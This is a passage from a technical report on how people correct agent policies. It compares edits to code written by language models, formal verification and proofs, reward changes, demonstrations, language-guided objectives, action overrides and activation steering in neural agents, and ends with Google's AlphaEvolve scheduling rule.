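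The split makes the strategy easier to find. The original C++ code referred to a specific floor by number in 510 places. After the split, 467 such references were in the rules, and only 24 were left in the part of the machine that helps choose actions, mostly for facts such as which floors are lit. So a person who wants different behavior on floor 7 knows which files to search.

Predicting the effect of a change is still difficult. A rule near the bottom acts only if more than a hundred rules above it don't, and many rules depend on the program's memory. Moving a rule up the list changes the player's behavior in every state where both that rule and one it has moved above match. The lines also vary in clarity. One published line, `if (target<a.level) return travel(0);`, sends the player up when the target floor is above the current one, which is fairly easy to guess. Another sets `SR_SIMPLE=0`,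 which keeps more of the usual equipment preparation for harder tasks, but a reader couldn't guess that from the name.

The study did not test whether people can edit the rules. Gallego wrote short messages about what to attempt next, and the agents wrote the code. The evidence that the rules are editable also comes from coding agents. In five separate searches, agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns a list of goals into helper code and a new rule for the strategy. With these compilers, the player completed 71.3% of 48 unfamiliar tasks on average. The original strategy, with only a filter that stopped the player from using up required reserves, completed 36.2%.

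The list of goals looks better suited to human editing than the rules do. One task is to reach floor 1, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal, keep at least two from then on, and reach floor 2. A person can write this without reading any of the 149 rules, and the compiler translates it without running a language model. But the goal language can only express a sequence of floors and materials, and the experiment used only the surface and the first three floors below it. If the player keeps dying on trips for food, changing the goals can't fix that. So far, the split has let coding agents edit the program, and has probably made it easier for an experienced programmer to find where to start.

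### What a proof can guarantee

Tests check a policy only in the worlds where it was run, while formal verification covers a whole range of states, as in the throttle proof by Verma and colleagues. In a LunarLander example from Kohler and colleagues, a solver can search for any state close to the ground in which the policy would push the craft toward the ground. If no such state exists, the policy can't make that mistake. They also point out that nobody knows how to design a set of questions that covers every risk.

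*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes stepwise verification, which checks single actions, from multi-step verification. Multi-step verification is more informative for an edited controller because it follows the states that the new actions lead to. Checking a single action doesn't show where the craft will be ten steps later.

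*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) did this for decision trees. One of its tasks was CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Each of these four numbers starts between −0.05 and 0.05, so the possible starts form a four-dimensional box.

The verifier moves the whole box forward instead of simulating one start at a time. If the tree tests whether the angle is below 0.01, for example, the verifier cuts the box at 0.01, since the tree may choose different actions on the two sides. It then calculates where the physics takes each piece and draws a new box around the result. In symbols, it encloses the set

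$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \,\}$$

at every step. If no box ever leaves the safe range, in which the pole leans less than 12 degrees and the cart stays on its track, the policy is safe from every start for that many steps. The new boxes are slightly too large, so the verifier may raise a false alarm, but it can't miss a real failure within its model.

König and colleagues tried to verify six policies with nearly perfect average scores, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One tree failed in 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of finding such a failure. They also retrained their trees using the starts that led to possible failures. In MountainCar, where a car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps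 from every permitted start. Without those added starts, the same procedure succeeded in 46.

People didn't edit these trees, but they could use the same verifier after a hand edit. A check took a median of 23 seconds for MountainCar and three minutes for CartPole, on powerful graphics processors. It would have to run again after every change, because a proof about the old tree doesn't apply to the new one.

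The method is still limited to small problems with known physics. For CartPole, the verifier usually ran out of memory before it reached 200 steps, and the average proof after retraining covered about 93 steps. The Craftax program has 843 inputs and a large memory, and it runs for up to 100,000 steps, so a similar proof for a whole game is far beyond what the method can do. A proof about one part of the program, such as the filter that protects the player's reserves, is probably more realistic.

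Programs for puzzles with exact rules allow much broader proofs. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write both programs that produce a complete plan for any puzzle of a given type and proofs that the programs work, which the proof checker Lean can check. They obtained a program and a valid proof for 12 of 13 puzzle types. In one type, a worker walks along a one-way path, collects spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at the end. The proof covers paths of any length and any number of nuts, as long as there are at least as many spanners as nuts and the path never loops back.

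Someone who edits such a program doesn't have to read the new proof, because Lean checks it. But they do have to read the conditions, because the proof doesn't cover puzzles that violate them. A program can also be verified without being readable. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly, and used a model checker to calculate the probability that each network would meet its requirement. In all 18 runs, the network achieved the highest probability possible.

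## How correcting code compares with correcting a neural agent

People can correct a neural network even though they can't edit it line by line. They can change the reward and retrain the network, show it better behavior, overrule its actions, remove an input it relies on, or alter numbers inside it while it runs. Still, the argument for policy programs often depends on the contrast with neural networks. Kohler and colleagues, for example, make the fair point that the opacity of neural policies makes their faults harder to detect and correct.

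### Changing what the agent learns

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights to increase the total reward, so a different reward leads to different behavior. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on Atari agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot receives a list of objects, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and passes these to a small neural network. After training, a fitting procedure distills the network into a decision tree. People can also build extra rewards from the relations:

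$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is a relation, such as the distance between a skier and a flag, and $\alpha_k$ is a weight that a person chooses.

In the game Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags. The game deducts points for time at every step but counts the flags only at the end, which makes it hard to work out during training which moves helped. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. With these rewards, and without the inputs the researchers considered unimportant, agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 before the changes, −17,098 for random moves and −4,336 for human players.

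Someone who edits a program can read what it will do next, but someone who edits a neural agent's reward must train the agent to see how the edit changes its behavior, which took about seven hours in Skiing. The reward correction may also be code. In Kangaroo, the player should climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this with about a dozen lines of Python that reward progress toward the joey, and the agent then completed the level. Those lines contain magic constants too, such as 48 for the distance between floors.

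People can instead demonstrate the task, and training then brings the network's actions closer to theirs. In Zhu's race car study, participants who trained a network this way needed about 1.8 times as much driving data as those who could also give instructions for a program. When people can't demonstrate a behavior, they can compare recordings of attempts at it. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues repeatedly showed a person two clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

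### Correcting the objective in words

A demonstration shows what to do but not why. If someone carries coffee around a laptop, a robot could learn to avoid that part of the table, that laptop or all electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a method called FLEX that lets people give the reason in words. The robot plans the path $\tau$ with the highest reward

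$$R(\tau) = \theta^\top \Phi(\tau),$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ is a list of features of the path, such as its closeness to a laptop, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. GPT-4o edits the features, and demonstrations set the weights. If the user objects to coffee near the laptop, GPT-4o can add a feature for laptops, widen it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot will then also avoid a phone that appears on the table later.

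Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, corrected a simulated robot arm by typing. Each gave five corrections with FLEX and five with each of two simpler methods, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them from a long list. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. In a separate test with seven kinds of prepared correction, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale from the worst possible path (0) to the best (1), while the simpler methods scored as low as 0.43.

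The researchers told participants what the robot should care about and showed them the ideal path next to its current one, so participants did not have to notice the faults themselves. FLEX also can only partly act on a request such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", because the distance depends on a weight and words change only the features. In a program with a named safety margin, increasing this distance would be one of the easiest edits.

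With FLEX, people correct the description of the goal, and a planner computes the movements. This only partly avoids code, since GPT-4o writes each feature as a short function. A mistake in one of these functions could still make the robot act incorrectly, but a reader would have much less code to check than in a complete policy program.

### Overruling the agent

A separate rule can check each action before the agent carries it out, and substitute another if necessary:

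$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if the rule allows } \pi(s_t) \text{ in } s_t,\\ b(s_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $b$ is a simple fallback, such as stopping. The rule needs to know the state and the proposed action, but not how the policy chose it. It therefore works equally well with a network and a program.

Of the three hand edits that Kohler and colleagues made, only the one in Pong required access to the inside of the policy. The Seaquest rule, which sends the submarine up when it has a diver, never refers to the program below it. Someone could place the same rule in front of a neural policy, as long as the interface supplies the diver's position. The Tennis correction, which switches between two programs depending on the player's side of the net, would also work with two networks.

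Overruling an agent works best when a single action is wrong and a safe substitute is obvious, but it can't easily supply a plan. In Gallego's Craftax study, the original strategy with a filter to protect reserves completed only about half as many unfamiliar tasks as strategies compiled for those tasks. The filtered policy was a program, but a network would probably have had the same difficulty.

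### The same fault in Pong

The Pong fault allows a direct comparison because both research teams corrected agents that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered it by reading a SCoBot's decision tree, which chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles. Their importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, did not reveal the fault in the neural networks, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Reading the tree led the researchers to test both kinds of agent with the opponent made invisible. The networks and the SCoBots both dropped to the level of random play, which showed that the networks had the same fault.

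To correct the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents for 20 million frames. This took 5 hours and 42 minutes on average, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The new agents could play against an invisible opponent and scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before. In INTERPRETER's program, changing one name fixed the fault without any training.

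Both corrections took a person about equally little work, since deleting an object from a list takes no longer than replacing a name. Editing the program saved computer time and left five of the six tests unchanged, while retraining could change every decision. But INTERPRETER's program also came from a trained network, so editing it avoids only the second training run.

A network that receives object positions may not need retraining. Someone could copy the ball's height into the input for the opponent's height, which would have much the same effect as the edit to the program. Neither team reports trying this. The same change would be harder with a network that receives only pixels, because someone would have to draw a false paddle on every frame.

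Changing the reward can also correct the fault. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. The added reward also sped up early learning, because untrained agents hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

### Changing numbers inside the network

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. People can change some of these during play without changing the weights, and the remaining layers then use the changed numbers. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), with a network of 3.5 million weights that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network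 sometimes found it and sometimes headed for the corner.

The researchers examined 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations about halfway through the network, 32,768 numbers in all. They compared mazes with cheese in different places and found 11 grids in which high values marked the cheese's position. When they set a single activation in one of these grids to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

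To measure this, they calculated the average probability of each move on the direct path to a target:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of moves. Across all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the result was 0.647 with one altered activation and 0.695 with one in each of the 11 grids. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-move path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, since $0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$. It can recover from a wrong turn, so it would arrive more often than that, but this is far from reliable control. Actually moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, and squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target.

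The researchers also tried to strengthen or weaken each goal. They recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference during play, the network often ignored the cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek the cheese more. A similar edit for the corner could strengthen the attraction but not weaken it. So the two edits that worked made the original fault worse, and the two that should have corrected it had no effect.

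This experiment is the best evidence that people can adjust a trained network from the inside, but researchers had to analyze one network in detail to do it. Since then, researchers have used similar methods mostly on language models. In 2025, Bush and colleagues also used them to change the plans of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Describing what a network does

Before people can correct a network, they have to know what is wrong with it. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo summarize agents' behavior from 50 recorded episodes that software had turned into text. Most of the agents moved through small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched videos of the same agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the model's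 summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students' observations supported 84% of the model's points.

In a larger study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the model's summary to a video of selected moments. But as in the highway experiment, the prose helped people less than their preference for it suggested. When participants had to pick out the agent they had read about or watched from three short clips, the text gave them no significant advantage.

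One participant praised the text for explaining why an agent seemed to turn corners at random. But the language model had only a record of what the agent observed and did, so its explanation was a guess. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is almost always level with the ball, so such a summary would probably report that the agent follows the ball even if it follows the paddle. The decision tree shows which one the agent uses. Summaries are more useful for faults that are visible in behavior, such as repeated attempts to make a tool without the materials.

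### The methods side by side

The table combines results from these studies with judgments about how each method works.

| Method | Who can make the change | Time and data | How local it is | How to check it | Faults it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edit to code | Someone who can program | Often minutes, no data | A few lines, though later states may change | Read the change, compare actions, replay saved games | Missing inputs, badly fitted weights |
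| Instructed edit to code | Anyone who can describe the fault | Often a few minutes | One line to the whole program | Watch the agent, or have someone read the code | Faults nobody notices |
| New reward | Someone who can write a reward and run training | About 6 to 12 hours per Atari game | The whole policy may change | Play many new episodes | Goals that are hard to score |
| Demonstrations or comparisons | Anyone who can do or judge the task | Up to hours of human time, plus training | The whole policy may change | Play many new episodes | Situations missing from the examples |
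| Removed input | Someone who knows which input misleads the agent | Same as a new reward | The whole policy may change | Hide or alter the object in a test | Misuse of an input the task requires |
| Overriding rule | Someone who can program | Often minutes, no training | States where the rule applies | Read or prove the rule, then play | Bad plans made of permitted actions |
| Changed activations | A researcher with access to the network | No training, but long analysis | A few numbers with uncertain effects | Play many new episodes | Goals that nobody has located in the network |
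| Objective corrected in words | Anyone who can explain what matters | A sentence, plus demonstrations | Every path the feature affects | Look at the planned path | How much a feature matters, unusual preferences |

Code has its clearest advantage over a neural agent when the fault is in one place and the rest of the policy works well. Comparing the program's actions before and after the edit can then show whether the edit changed anything it shouldn't have. The same comparison is of little use for a retrained network, because its actions may differ from the old ones almost everywhere, and those differences may be improvements or errors.

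Demonstrations, comparisons and spoken or written corrections require no programming skills, so they are more accessible than editing code by hand. Instructing a language model to edit the code narrows this gap, but most of the people who did so never checked the code.

### What an agent loses by being code

Being able to edit a policy is less useful if the policy performs badly. INTERPRETER's programs matched their networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. Programs written by language models have similarly struggled to produce exact joint torques. In other tasks the performance gap is smaller or absent. For example, the programs tested across 57 Atari games fell slightly short of PPO.

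Perception can be a greater obstacle. INTERPRETER and the SCoBots both got their object positions from the console's memory, which a robot with a camera can't do. Even a list of correctly located objects may omit something important. Software that extracts objects from the screen may treat the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, although the player has to steer around them. A network that receives the whole image gets the walls too, but someone correcting a program has to change the interface to include them before editing the rules can help.

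Code can also amplify small errors in the input. The invented paddle controller at the start of this report aims at the ball's position plus four times its speed. Suppose software calculates the speed from the last two positions, $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. The target is then

$$x_t + 4(x_t - x_{t-1}) = 5x_t - 4x_{t-1}.$$

If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in the target has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2} \approx 19$ pixels. The controller's tolerance is only 2 pixels, so the paddle would jump about. A programmer could average the speed over more frames, but the program would then need more memory and respond more slowly to bounces.

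Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with errors of this size and with 5% of objects missing at random. The neural versions of their agents learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not report the same test for the decision trees, so it isn't known how much worse the trees would have done.

Trees also depended more than neural networks did on quantities people supplied. Without the precomputed distances and other relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural versions did significantly worse in only one. A network can learn to subtract one position from another, but a standard decision tree only compares single inputs with thresholds. This limitation matters less for a language model, which can write the subtraction in Python.

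### A readable rule in Google's data centers

Google has used a program written by language models in place of a learned policy on a very large scale. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, those processors go to waste. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs and automated tests score them. It found a short rule for ranking machines:

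$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg chooses the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.25$ and scores −2.5. Another has 8 processors and 128 gigabytes free, so $m$ is 0.0625 and the score is about −4.6. The rule picks the first machine, which leaves the extra memory on the second for a job that needs it.

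By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and because engineers can more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. This is evidence that Google, despite its expertise in neural networks, valued readable code enough to use it in an important system.

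Even this rule has misleading names. It favors machines on which the job takes up a small share of the free CPU and memory, but the published code calls these two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. "Residual" normally means what is left over, so someone who took the names literally would think that the rule favors machines with little capacity left after the job.

Google's account does not show that people can correct such rules by hand, because it describes no fault that an engineer found by reading the code and no edit made after deployment. The rule is also much simpler than most game controllers, and it ranks only machines that Borg has already identified as suitable, which limits the harm a bad choice can do. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further successes, including a rule that cut the extra data written by one of Google's databases by 20%, but it also reports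 no hand edits.

According to Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, engineers also compiled a learned model directly into the same scheduler, Borg, so that they could test and release it as carefully as the rest of the software. A neural policy can therefore meet some of the practical requirements that favored the readable rule.

People who work with AlphaEvolve mostly correct it before it produces its final program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts steer it in mathematical research with a written problem statement and a simple starting program. They spent months finding the unstated constraints and ways of scoring that led to valid solutions. That work closely resembles designing a reward for a neural agent, even though the result is code.
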